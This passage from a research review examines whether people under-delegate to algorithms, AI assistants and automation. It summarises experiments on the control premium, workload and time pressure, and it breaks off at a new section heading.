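Participants handed over the choice in only about 29% of trials. When handing over was the better option, they kept the choice about 47% of the time in trials with gains and 48% in trials with losses. They made the opposite mistake, handing over when they should have kept the choice, in about 5% of the trials where it was possible. Overconfidence explains some of this, since participants thought they were right 57% of the time. Even with that belief taken into account, they wrongly kept the choice in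 42% to 44% of the relevant trials and wrongly gave it up in 8% to 9%. For participants to use an algorithm half the time, it had to offer £2.50 more than they expected from their own choice, or £3.53 more when the stake was a loss.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that participants knew this was costing them money. When asked how often they had made the right decision about delegating, participants were accurate on average. The error rates imply that they were right about 74% of the time. But participants could know that about a quarter of their decisions were wrong without knowing which ones, and the correlation between a person's estimate and their actual accuracy was modest (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains). The experimenters also asked about ability only once, at the end. Someone who thought they had spotted a rule for a particular pair of shapes could have kept that choice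 because they believed it would pay. Owens and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about every question separately.

| Experiment | Alternative to one's own decision | Participants | Control premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | Another person's answer | 86, plus 22 who stated no beliefs | 8–15% of expected earnings |
| Bartling and colleagues | Another person's decision | 69 principals | 16.7% difference in price |
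| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | An algorithm's decision | 50 | £2.50 on a choice worth £5; £3.53 for losses |

The average premium was positive in all three experiments, and because their methods differed, a flaw in one method is unlikely to explain all of it. Its size varied widely. The premium over the algorithm was about half the value of the choice, several times the figure for the quiz. That doesn't show that people dislike algorithms more than they dislike other people, because the tasks, the prizes and the ways of measuring beliefs all differed. The £2.50 also overstates what participants lost, because it applies at the point of indifference and many offers were far from that point. Averaged over all the trials with gains, their choices earned £0.71 less per trial than the best choices would have.

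### Choices about AI systems in 2026

Recent studies of AI offer people options besides keeping a decision or giving it up. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, to judge an AI system's answers to seven questions about short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said how they would handle a similar task in future. In the 392 trials, they chose to use the AI and check its output 58.7% of the time, refuse its help 29.1% of the time and delegate fully 12.2% of the time.

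Trust made a large difference to these choices, but even in the 217 trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, participants kept some control 79.3% of the time. They usually did so by choosing to check (146 trials) rather than by refusing help (26), and they delegated fully in the other 45. No one who gave the highest rating refused help.

These figures provide little evidence about under-delegation, because there is no benchmark for the best choice. Checking a system that sometimes makes mistakes is often sensible, and some participants had seen answers with deliberate errors. Chiatti and colleagues also measured intentions. Participants received no pay, handed over no actual work and faced no consequences, so they could say they would check without having to do it.

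In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three, with money at stake. Players exchanged coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model. An "Advisor" recommended a move that the player could change, a "Coach" commented on a move the player had drafted, and a "Delegate" made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help. Afterwards, they said which form they would want in another game.

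| Form of help | Players who preferred it | Share of offers made with it when available | Change in group gains compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44.0% | 54.9% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15.2% | 43.4% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19.3% | 48.5% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21.4% | – | – |

The last column is in percentage points, with 100 being the largest gain a group could have made. Groups without AI, in an earlier study, achieved 53.7% of that gain. The most popular form of help thus barely changed group earnings, while the Delegate raised them the most. Players who preferred the Advisor often said that it left them in control.

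The results don't clearly show that these players gave up earnings to keep control. The Delegate's advantage is uncertain (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for multiple comparisons), and the gain to individuals is more uncertain still. In the games with a Delegate, players who never used it to make an offer did slightly better on average than those who did. Those who never used it may have been better traders, but a player watching their own earnings would have had no clear reason to delegate. Zhu and colleagues also chose not to tell players that the AI outperformed people at the game, so preferring the Advisor may have been a sensible precaution. When the Delegate was the only help available, players let it make nearly half their offers, so they seem to have been much less reluctant to delegate than the 19.3% preference figure alone would suggest.

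People's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy therefore need separate attention. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which 240 people worked through grammar, travel-planning and picture questions, ten of each. They either answered each question themselves or let a simulated AI answer it. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. Participants saw the correct answer every time, then restated their confidence in themselves and in the AI.

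Beliefs about the AI mattered most. By the study's estimates, believing the AI was 10 points more accurate raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while being 10 points more self-confident lowered them by about 14%. A person who only wants correct answers should compare the AI's chances of being right with their own, and so should delegate less when they feel surer of themselves. The effect of self-confidence is therefore not evidence that people wanted control for its own sake.

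After each answer, participants adjusted their estimate of the AI's accuracy by only about half as much as they should have under probability theory. They also carried their impressions into unrelated tasks. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting estimate about 3 points higher in the next. Someone who first meets an AI system on a task it does badly may therefore keep refusing its help with tasks it does well. An observer who knew only the system's true accuracy would mistake this refusal for a large control premium, when much of it came from an outdated belief.

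### Using AI when it saves no time

People also hand over work that they could do just as quickly themselves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three studies with a total of 2,691 people. The studies used 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. In the first study, participants could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for help, and did so on 47% of tasks. When a separate group was asked which tasks they would want to do with AI, they chose it for only 33%.

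In the second study, one group predicted how long the tasks would take, and the researchers randomly assigned other people to do them with or without the chatbot. The predictors expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, people with the chatbot were 10 seconds slower. Predictions for unaided work were close to the actual time (99 seconds against 93.7), so the error came from overestimating how fast people would be with the chatbot.

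Participants spent most of their time on the handover itself, averaging 48.7 seconds writing their prompts and 37.6 seconds dealing with the replies. People seem to leave out this set-up and checking time when they imagine using AI. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from 1,237 people. AI saved no time overall but saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. The chatbot took under three seconds to generate a reply, so a faster model would have helped very little. A more capable model might help if people could ask for more in fewer words or spend less time on the answer. The two papers share authors and many of their tasks, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

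Saving effort is another reason to use AI. In the smaller study, people with the chatbot rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale, even though they took just as long. Reported effort fell by a similar amount in the larger study when the researchers randomly assigned who used AI. But when participants decided for themselves, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. People who asked for help may have been finding the task harder, which would make the random assignment results a better guide to AI's effect on effort. If so, someone who uses AI on a task it doesn't speed up may get easier work without giving anything up. Their choice would be a mistake only if they made it to save time, which many participants in the third study gave as their reason.

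Using the chatbot also made people more likely to choose it later. In the third study, people who had to use it for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, while those who had to work alone chose it for 27.7%.

These results seem to contradict the experiments on the control premium because the decisions were different. People in all these studies readily accepted help that left the final decision to them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help still reads the reply and writes the final answer, the Advisor's users could change its offers, and the students in Milan could check the AI's output. The evidence for a premium comes mainly from choices in which people would have given up the final decision.

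### From a single decision to a heavy workload

Most of these experiments gave people enough time and only one thing to do. Participants in the shape experiment could take as long as they liked over their own choices, and when they handed one over, they waited about two seconds for the algorithm. In the quiz, handing over did not reduce the work, because participants answered their own ten questions whichever way they had bet. None of these experiments measured how people weigh control against the attention that handing over frees for other tasks.

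Whether an operator hands over control depends partly on the size of the premium. In the invented task-battery example, handing over the steering raised the total score from 260 to 310, so keeping it meant losing 50 points. An operator willing to give up 15% of their score to stay in control, the upper figure from the quiz, would accept a loss of at most 39 points and would hand over. One willing to give up half, as in the shape experiment, would keep steering. Overload usually increases the benefit of handing over. If the premium is a fixed amount, that benefit should eventually exceed it, much as participants in the quiz took the better bet when the gap was wide. If the premium grows with the stakes, as Bartling and colleagues found, people may keep control even when they lose a lot by doing so.

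The trading game comes closest to including time pressure. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than ten of them to respond. Zhu and colleagues think this delay pushed players with the Advisor or Coach to make quick offers of their own, which would not require that they wanted control. Players who wanted AI help in future also reported more mental effort than those who wanted none, which fits the idea that people accept help more readily when a task strains them. But all players had the same amount of work, and those who wanted no AI help may have found the game easier.

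Chiatti and colleagues propose a more direct test. Participants would get too many video questions to answer by hand in the time available, but could pass parts of the work to an AI system. The researchers would record what participants hand over, check and take back.

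## Experiments on handing over tasks under heavy load

A direct test of reluctance under overload would give people more work than they can do, let them pass some of it to automation with almost no effort, and measure what they lose by keeping work they could have handed over. Several experiments have done part of this, and in most of them people handed over much of their work, though rarely all of it.

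### Sharing a tracking task with a computer

In *Offloading under cognitive load*, students did a demanding visual task with a partner that never made a mistake. Each trial began with 19 circles, six of them highlighted as targets. The student clicked on the targets they wanted to track, from none to all six. The circles then all turned the same grey and moved for 11 seconds, after which the student had to pick out the chosen targets again. Students gained a point for each correct pick and lost one for each wrong pick.

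After 25 trials alone, the students did 50 more with the computer, which took every target they had not chosen and added its points to theirs. Wahn and colleagues told 26 students nothing about the computer's ability and told another 26 that it was always right, however many targets it had.

| | Told nothing about the computer | Told it was flawless |
|---|---|---|
| Targets tracked alone | 3.42 | 3.35 |
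| Targets kept when working with the computer | 2.68 | 2.19 |
| Student's accuracy alone | 94% | 93% |
| Student's accuracy when working with the computer | 97% | 97% |
| Estimated joint score, out of 6 | 5.84 | 5.87 |

The last row is a calculation from the other figures. A wrong pick leaves the pair two points worse off than a correct one, so a student who keeps n targets and gets a share a of them right can expect a joint score of

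6 − 2n(1 − a).

Participants would have scored the maximum of 6 points per trial by handing over every target. By this estimate, the first group lost about 0.16 points per trial by keeping some targets and the second about 0.13, or 2% to 3% of the maximum. If they had kept as many targets as they tracked alone, with the same accuracy as before, they would have lost 0.41 and 0.47 points. They therefore achieved well over half of the gain available from handing over more targets.

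This is under-delegation, but the loss was small. A much weaker preference for control than Owens and colleagues measured in their quiz experiment would be enough to explain it. Boredom might also explain it, since a student who handed over all six targets had nothing to do but watch. The students received a flat €10, so losing points cost them no money, and some may have felt that they ought to do the task they had come to do. Their answers to a desire-for-control questionnaire did not predict how many targets they handed over, although 52 people is a small sample for detecting such a link.

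Students who knew that the computer was flawless kept about half a target fewer for themselves than those who did not, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.117). The data hardly favour either conclusion, as they are only 1.27 times as likely if the information had no effect as if it had one.

Everyone worked alone first, so tiredness could have made them track fewer targets later. Wahn and colleagues checked this against an earlier experiment in which 32 people tracked targets without a computer's help for 100 trials. Those people did not take on fewer targets as the trials went on, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

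The experiment provides less evidence about overload, because students set their own load even when they worked alone. They chose three or four targets, which is close to the usual human limit of about four, and nobody made them exceed it.

### Giving people something else to do

To find out whether boredom had kept people from handing over more of the task, Wahn and Schmitz (2024), in *A bonus task boosts people’s willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, repeated the experiment with 78 new students and a second task. Students who handed over all six targets in a trial could solve a puzzle on paper, finding a rotated copy of a figure, while the computer did the tracking. The puzzle needed the same kind of visual attention as the tracking, so students could not do both at once.

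Two groups earned 10 cents for each correct puzzle, up to €5 over the 50 trials, but lost this bonus and €5 of their €15 fee if their overall tracking accuracy fell below 90%. Of these, the group that knew nothing about the computer handed over the whole tracking task in 51% of trials, and the group that knew it was flawless did so in 82%. A third group also knew the computer was flawless but earned nothing for the puzzles, and handed over the whole task in 57% of trials.

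Wahn and Schmitz also compared the share of their solo load that students later gave to the computer. This share averaged 70% in the two paid groups and 28% in the earlier experiments without puzzles. They did not randomly assign students to the old and new experiments, but the same experimenter ran both in the same laboratory within about 18 months, and the students performed similarly when working alone.

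Students in the uninformed group solved 84% of their puzzles. At the study's payment rates, a student who handed over every trial and did all 50 puzzles could therefore expect to gain about €4.20 if the computer was accurate enough and to lose €5 if it was not. By this estimate, handing over every trial made sense only for a student who was at least 54% sure the computer was accurate enough. Ten of the 26 later said they thought it could track fewer than six targets, so it was reasonable for them to keep some of the work.

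In the informed, paid group, 24 of the 26 students believed the computer could handle all six targets. The group still kept at least one target in 18% of trials. At their success rate of 89%, this cost them about 9 cents each time, or 80 cents of a possible €4.45 over the session. Some of them may have preferred tracking circles to rotating figures.

Wahn and Schmitz conclude that having another task to do makes people more willing to hand over work, even without extra pay. The comparison with the earlier experiment supports this, since informed students gave up about twice as much of their load when they had unpaid puzzles to do. It is less clear whether pay increased this further. Paid students gave up 85% of their load and unpaid students 68%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), with only 26 people in each group.

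A busy operator always has other work waiting, so if people keep tasks partly to avoid sitting idle, an experiment with a single task will exaggerate how much an overloaded person would keep. But these students never had too much to do either, because they did the puzzles instead of the tracking. Wahn and Schmitz suggest making people track more targets than they can manage, and expect that they would then hand over more.

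### Aviators with four jobs at once

In the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, people handle lights, a radio, steering and fuel tanks at once, so the tasks compete with one another. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave the US Army's version to 17 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators steered with a joystick in one hand and used a mouse with the other. An on-screen panel let them automate any of the four tasks. If their performance on a task fell below a set level, a prompt suggested automating it.

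Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes. The researchers set the automation to 70% reliability in two trials and 90% in the other two, by changing how fast it responded and how far it let performance stray.

These aviators were not generally reluctant to hand over control. In 59 of the 68 trials (87%), the aviator automated the fuel without being prompted. They did the same for the steering in 51 trials (75%), the radio in 25 (37%) and the lights in 24 (35%). The fuel and the steering need almost constant attention, while a light needs only an occasional button press. Automating the lights therefore saves little attention, and the aviator still has to think about whether to do it. The aviators behaved roughly as if they were comparing the attention a handover frees with the attention it takes.

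Scores were 1.06 points higher for every additional 10 percentage points of the time that a job was automated. If the automation caused this, leaving it off lowered aviators' scores. But the aviators chose when to use it. An aviator who was coping well may have had more attention to spare for the panel, and the jobs aviators automated most may have been easier to score well on. Ranes and colleagues' statistical model accounts for lasting differences between aviators, but this solves only part of the problem. The Army's software can force a handover, so an experimenter could assign automation at random and compare the scores.

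Rated workload was no lower when aviators used the automation more. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators kept monitoring the automation, so the work felt no lighter. The aviators may instead have used the freed attention to do their remaining tasks better. Letting them choose when to use the automation could also hide a real benefit. Suppose an aviator feels swamped and switches it on, and their workload falls from high to moderate. Their rating will look no better than that of a colleague who had a moderate workload all along and never needed help. The same problem affected Yu and colleagues' chatbot studies when people chose whether to use AI.

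### What the aviators' choices show about load, reliability and trust

Aviators in the study used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, and the order of the easy and hard stages made little difference to their use. These findings seem to suggest that the aviators ignored both conditions.

Comparing the two orders is a weak test of load. Each trial had five stages, with difficulty levels of 3, 9, 6, 9 and 3 in one order and 9, 3, 9, 6 and 9 in the other. If the stages were equally long, the average level was 6 in the first order and 7.2 in the second, and both orders mixed easy and very hard work. An aviator could have switched on the automation in every hard stage and still shown similar totals in both orders. There is also little reason to expect the order itself to matter. Setting up automation before a busy period helped in the backlog example because it took ten seconds,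 but here it took only a mouse click. A better test would compare how often aviators switched the automation on during stages at level 3 and at level 9.

The reliability result is also hard to interpret. Aviators had only five minutes to notice that the automation was slower or less exact, while doing several other tasks. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both settings may have seemed good enough. A person with four tasks can benefit from automation that does one of them imperfectly, so using both settings equally isn't necessarily a mistake. With only 17 aviators, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

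Workload did predict whether aviators accepted a prompt. Their average workload rating was about 31% higher where they accepted one than where they did not. This goes against the idea that people become less willing to give up control as their workload rises, and suggests that prompts may work on people who are too busy to consider the panel on their own. But prompts appeared only when performance had dropped, so struggling aviators would have seen more of them and had more chances to accept. This could explain some of the difference if the comparison includes periods without a prompt.

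Aviators who switched on the automation themselves used it for longer than those who accepted a prompt. Ranes and colleagues see this as a sign that people stick with their own decisions. A simpler explanation is that someone can switch on the automation in the first second of a five-minute trial, whereas a prompt appears only after performance falls, when less time is left.

Aviators who were generally more inclined to trust automation gave this automation higher trust ratings after the trials, but neither measure was related to delegation, compliance or reliance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that distrust explains every case in which an aviator left the automation off, because a sample of 17 contains few people at either extreme, and an aviator may trust the automation to handle the lights well and still see no point in switching it on.

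### Handing over more tasks in one message

In *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, a study at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people, mostly mid-career military officers, to put out a simulated forest fire. Participants moved fire trucks around a map and could ask an automated agent to send water trucks to refill them. They had to type their requests, whereas the aviators could hand over a job with a click. The agent was really a researcher in the next room following a script, a method known as a "Wizard of Oz" study.

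Participants fought the fire three times, for ten minutes each, with a more capable agent each time. The first agent accepted one refill per message. The second accepted two and warned participants when a truck was low on water. The third accepted three and asked whether to go on to refill other trucks, which a participant could approve by typing a single letter.

The median number of messages hardly changed, from 14 in the first scenario to 15 in the other two, but the median number of tasks in those messages rose from 14 in the first scenario to 20.5 in the third. Participants handed over significantly more tasks in the second scenario than in the first. The number did not clearly increase from the second to the third, perhaps because three trucks seldom needed water at once.

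This pattern fits the idea that the effort of handing over tasks limits how much people hand over. If someone fighting a fire will write a message only about every 40 seconds, a message that covers two refills gets more done for the same effort. As in the backlog example, bundling spreads the set-up time over more items.

The extra handovers have other possible explanations. Every participant met the agents in the same order, so they had more practice by the time they could bundle. Practice would probably have increased the number of messages too, which did not happen, but participants may have learned when a refill was worth requesting. The later agents also gave warnings and asked permission to continue, so participants may have made some of the extra handovers because they were prompted, rather than because they decided to delegate. Brown and colleagues did not test bundling separately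 from these features.

The study's summary reports that workload stayed the same, but the evidence is less clear. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 100 every minute. Three minutes into each scenario, a second fire broke out, and the agent reported it in the chat window without any sound or flashing signal. Only four of the first ten participants noticed. Those who missed it put out the first fire, thought they had finished, and reported a low workload while the second fire was still burning.

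For the other ten participants, an experimenter stepped in at the five-minute mark if they had not seen the message. Their median ratings were 60, 67.5 and 50 in the three scenarios, but the differences could be due to chance. Brown and colleagues consider it unresolved whether better automation reduces workload.

The missed fire shows a problem with using ratings to decide whether someone needs help. People can rate only the work they know about. Some of the lowest ratings came from people who were failing at a task because they did not know it existed, so they would have had no reason to hand it over.

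The study also cannot establish that the extra handovers helped. Performance stayed about the same in the three scenarios, and the researchers thought that success depended mostly on finding a good firefighting strategy. Participants who kept refilling the trucks by hand may have performed no worse for it.

### Leading or following an AI partner

One small experiment does seem to show people holding on to control under strain. In a master's thesis, *Working Easier or Working Harder?*, Zhang (2026) had 27 people play a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two partners prepare and serve meals against the clock. Their partner was an AI agent built on a language model. The AI assigned the jobs in one mode, and the person assigned them in the other. Participants could press a button to ask to switch modes.

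Zhang estimated cognitive load from participants' pupil size, on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants preferred the AI to lead 55.7% of the time when the estimate was below 3, but only 18.9% of the time when it was above 7. Taken at face value, these results mean that people became much less willing to follow the AI as their load rose.

The evidence does not support that reading. About 97% of the variation in average pupil-based load was between people, and only 3% was between rounds played by the same person. The comparison is therefore mostly between different people, and is weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind as the game became harder. Zhang's significance test also treated almost 80,000 moments of play as independent, although they came from only 27 players, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

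The direction of cause is also uncertain, because instructing an AI while cooking may be demanding, so leading could have raised the load. When Zhang used participants' own ratings of load, the gap shrank to 7.5 percentage points (32.5% against 25.0%), and the ratings and pupil measurements tended slightly to move in opposite directions. The button did not work in two of the four rounds, so Zhang had to infer the preferred mode from attempts to press it.

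Following the AI was also not much of a handover, because the player still had to cook. Average scores in the two modes differed by about 8 points, which could be due to chance, so they don't show that players who insisted on leading did worse. The thesis is not good evidence that strain makes people keep control, but it gives a reason to run a better experiment, in which the experimenter raises and lowers each player's load.

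In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess players shared every move with an AI. On each turn, they either chose which type of piece to move and let the AI make the move, or let the AI choose the type and made the move themselves. Players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. Both roles gave the AI half the decision, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have refused to hand over control.

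The interviews are more useful here than the counts because they show why players handed over the part they did. Of two players who were short of time, one let the AI choose the type of piece, which left fewer moves to think about, and the other chose the piece and let the AI make the move because it would be faster. Several chose the piece type themselves to limit the damage the AI could do, one of them after an early AI move had lost a knight. Players gave up whichever half of the decision seemed to take longer, unless they were afraid of what the AI would do with it, so time pressure did not push them all towards control or all away from it.

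Moves made just after a switch were worse, with an average loss of 0.79 pawns compared with 0.60 otherwise. Changing roles may have distracted players from the game. Players may also have switched when they were already confused, although a measure of how critical the position was did not differ significantly before switches. The researchers did not vary the time limit or the difficulty, so neither explanation can be tied to load.

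### Experiments that control the load

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues also varied the load on purpose, but gave operators a different choice. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, they put 27 people, nearly all without flying experience, in a simulated surveillance aircraft flown by an AI pilot. Participants had to watch 10 ships moving at 5 knots in the easier condition, and 20 ships moving at 15 knots, with a more complicated search pattern, in the harder one. Each person worked at both levels with four versions of the AI pilot, and the software recorded every click on the map to send the aircraft somewhere else.

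Unlike in the usual design, the automation is already running, so the operator needs to act only to take back some control. The effort of setting up the automation therefore cannot explain why they do so. The researchers report that the task load and the AI pilot's behaviour affected how well people and the AI worked together. But a click on the map is an ambiguous sign of reluctance. Operators may redirect the aircraft because they dislike leaving the route to the AI or because they have just spotted an interesting ship, and the harder condition has twice as many ships to spot.

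A click also had different effects across the four versions of the AI pilot. In one version, the aircraft followed the click immediately. In another, the click was a request that the AI pilot could decline. In a third, the aircraft flew to the chosen point but steered around ships on the way. Operators may therefore click more with one version than another because of what a click does in that version, so click counts cannot measure how much operators want control unless it is also known why they clicked.

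In Wagner's *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation*, the automation also started in charge. People held a visual pattern in memory while they watched a simulated drive and decided whether to take over. In one experiment they faced an ambiguous hazard, and in the other the automation failed. Wagner varied the load at random moments in the session by changing the memory task, instead of waiting for load to arise.

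The effect of load on the decisions depended on how far through the session people were and on whether load had just jumped from low to high or dropped from high to low. A sudden change may matter as much as the level, and averages over a whole trial, such as those in the aviator study, would not show this. However, Wagner's experiments concern taking control back. A driver who is slow to do so may not have noticed the hazard, which is different from an operator seeing a switch that would relieve them and not using it.

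*SAHRTA* (2020) describes a pilot study in which workload varied much more than it did for the aviators. Participants worked for 52.5 minutes in seven blocks of too little, normal or too much work, ordered to include every change from one level to another. But the system decided when to take over tasks, so participants had no opportunity to show reluctance.

These experiments can still show whether help at a busy moment improves the result, the other half of the claim. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies in which the division of work could change during the task, and compared them with manual work or fixed automation. Performance was better by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60), and workload ratings were better by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75). Johnson reports that in several experiments with simulated process control or multiple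 drones, well-timed help let operators maintain their detection rate or accuracy when the load surged.

The fall in workload contrasts with the aviator study. One reason may be that experimenters in such studies usually decide who gets the changing automation, so help does not go only to the people who felt they needed it most. The average does not measure how well operators choose for themselves, because Johnson included both adaptive and adaptable automation.

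Johnson also describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues that compared the two directly. People under high stress adopted more active strategies and felt more confident when they could set the automation themselves. In an experiment with little stress, no type of automation had a clear advantage in performance. Stress differs from having too much work, and a confident operator may still choose badly. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* cites a 2021 paper by de Winter and Hancock for the view that adaptable automation improves overall performance only to a limited extent.

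Automation can add to the workload of people supervising several drones. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people monitoring a group of drones reported a higher workload as the drones took more actions on their own and displayed more explanations. The participants could not choose how much the drones did. If they could have, keeping some drones under simpler control might have been a sensible way to limit what they had to watch.

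A more decisive experiment could use existing methods. Participants would work through blocks of light, normal and excessive load on the Army's task battery, choosing for themselves what to automate. In other blocks, the software would assign the automation at random, which would show how much each handover helps at each level of load. Overload makes people under-delegate if they use the automation less than would help them and the gap widens under excessive load, but not if they use it more as its benefit grows.

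No experiment so far has combined a controlled change in load, an easy way to hand work over, and a measure of what people lose by keeping it.

| Experiment | Did the experimenter vary the load? | Was handing over free of effort? | Was the loss from keeping control measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wahn and colleagues | No; students chose how many targets to track | Yes; the computer took the rest | It can be estimated, at 2% to 3% of the maximum score |
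| Wahn and Schmitz | No; puzzles replaced the tracking | Yes | It can be estimated, at about 9 cents per trial in the informed, paid group |
| Ranes and colleagues | Yes, but they compared only two mixed orders | Almost; one click | No; aviators chose when to use automation |
| Brown and colleagues | No; each scenario had the same fires | No; participants typed requests | No |
| Zhang | No; pupil size and ratings only | Almost, but following the AI was still work | No; scores did not differ clearly between modes |
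| Nargund and colleagues | No | Players had to choose a role every turn | No; only the quality of moves after a switch |
| Agbeyibor and colleagues | Yes; 10 slow or 20 faster ships | The AI was already flying | No; operators chose when to redirect it |
| Wagner | Yes; a memory task | The automation was already driving | Only whether taking over was correct |
| *SAHRTA* | Yes; three levels | No choice; the system moved tasks | No |

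## Experiments on following automated advice under time pressure

Many automated systems recommend a decision and leave a person to accept or reject it. In several experiments, people followed such recommendations more often when they had less time, contrary to the idea that pressure simply makes people hold on to control. Following the recommendations more often does not always improve their results.

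### Complying with a reliable aid

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises an influential experiment by Rice and Keller (2009). Participants with plenty of time tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable automated aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while those under time pressure tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

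In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied both time pressure and the reliability of an automated aid. In a simulated drone search for targets, people under time pressure depended on the aid more than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved results when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made results worse when the aid was unreliable.

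An invented example shows how having less time can lead to a better result. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p when working alone. The aid is right with probability r, and its errors are unrelated to the person's. When the two disagree, the person follows the aid in a fraction f of cases, chosen at random. The pair is then right with probability

pr + f·r(1 − p) + (1 − f)·p(1 − r).

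The first term covers questions that both the person and the aid get right. The second covers questions where only the aid is right and the person accepts its answer, and the third covers questions where only the person is right and overrides the aid.

| | Pair's accuracy with an aid that is right 95% of the time | Pair's accuracy with an aid that is right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ample time: p = 75%, f = 50% | 85% | 70% |
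| Time pressure: p = 60%, f = 90% | 91.5% | 64.5% |

With the better aid, time pressure makes the person less accurate but the pair more accurate, because the person overrides fewer correct answers. With the poorer aid, the pair becomes less accurate, but not because the person complies more. If the hurried person had followed the poorer aid in only half of the disagreements, the pair would have been right just 62.5% of the time. So the drop that Rice and colleagues found with an unreliable aid doesn't show that participants were wrong to comply. Whether they were wrong depends on whether the aid was less accurate than they were under the same time pressure.

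People who always followed the aid would be exactly as accurate as the aid. Some of Rice and Keller's participants were apparently more accurate, so they must have overridden the aid mainly when it was wrong, which requires some judgement of their own.

According to *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023), people with little attention to spare are more likely to decide by intuition. But haste can't fully explain why people follow automated advice. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students did two sessions of target detection with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had been under time pressure in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had more time to overrule it, and performed just as well. They seem to have learned that complying worked. Some people with ample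 time may override a good aid because they have never tried following it consistently.

Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. This may be because people have less to gain from following the aid on an easy task. In the invented example, a person who is right 75% of the time and overrides the better aid in half of their disagreements would gain 10 percentage points in accuracy by always complying. If the task were easy enough for the person to be right 90% of the time, they would gain only 2.5 points.

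### Time pressure and sensitivity

The percentage of correct answers combines how well people can tell targets from everything else with how ready they are to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. The hit rate H is the share of targets that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of target-free images in which they report a target anyway. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart, is

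d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

| Invented screener | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ample time | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Readier to report a target | 93% | 31% | 2.0 |
| Worse at telling images apart | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |

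*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024) reports two experiments that measured sensitivity. Participants searched a simulated medical image for target letters, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. They uncovered the image with the mouse, so the researchers could see how much of it each participant searched. Time pressure varied from trial to trial in the first experiment and from block to block in the second.

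In both experiments, time pressure lowered people's sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. People searched less of the image under time pressure, and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the aid's recommendations without checking them thoroughly.

Yet people using the aid were less sensitive than the aid alone, whether or not time was short. The aid protected them from the effects of haste, but they would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. In Rice and Keller's results, by contrast, time pressure raised people's performance to the level of the aid.

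In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found no clear evidence that an automated aid protected performance from time pressure. They analysed 45 novices who had either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in an X-ray image. In half of the trials, participants first saw the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of the time. Average sensitivity, on a measure similar to d′, was 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5 seconds. The aid made no clear difference under either time limit.

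The aid alone scored 2.59, so people with 10 seconds had good reason to trust their own judgment. People with 5 seconds were less sensitive than the aid but showed no sign of depending on it more. They lost little accuracy as a result, since they were right 83.7% of the time and the aid 85%. But they missed about 15% of the weapons, while the aid missed only about 3%. Some of their misses may have come from running out of time, because the experimenters counted a late answer as "no threat".

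Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. Their time limits were less severe, their aid was only moderately reliable, and the task was fairly easy for people to do alone. The last reason fits Tunstall and Rice's finding about easy targets.

### When the advice is wrong

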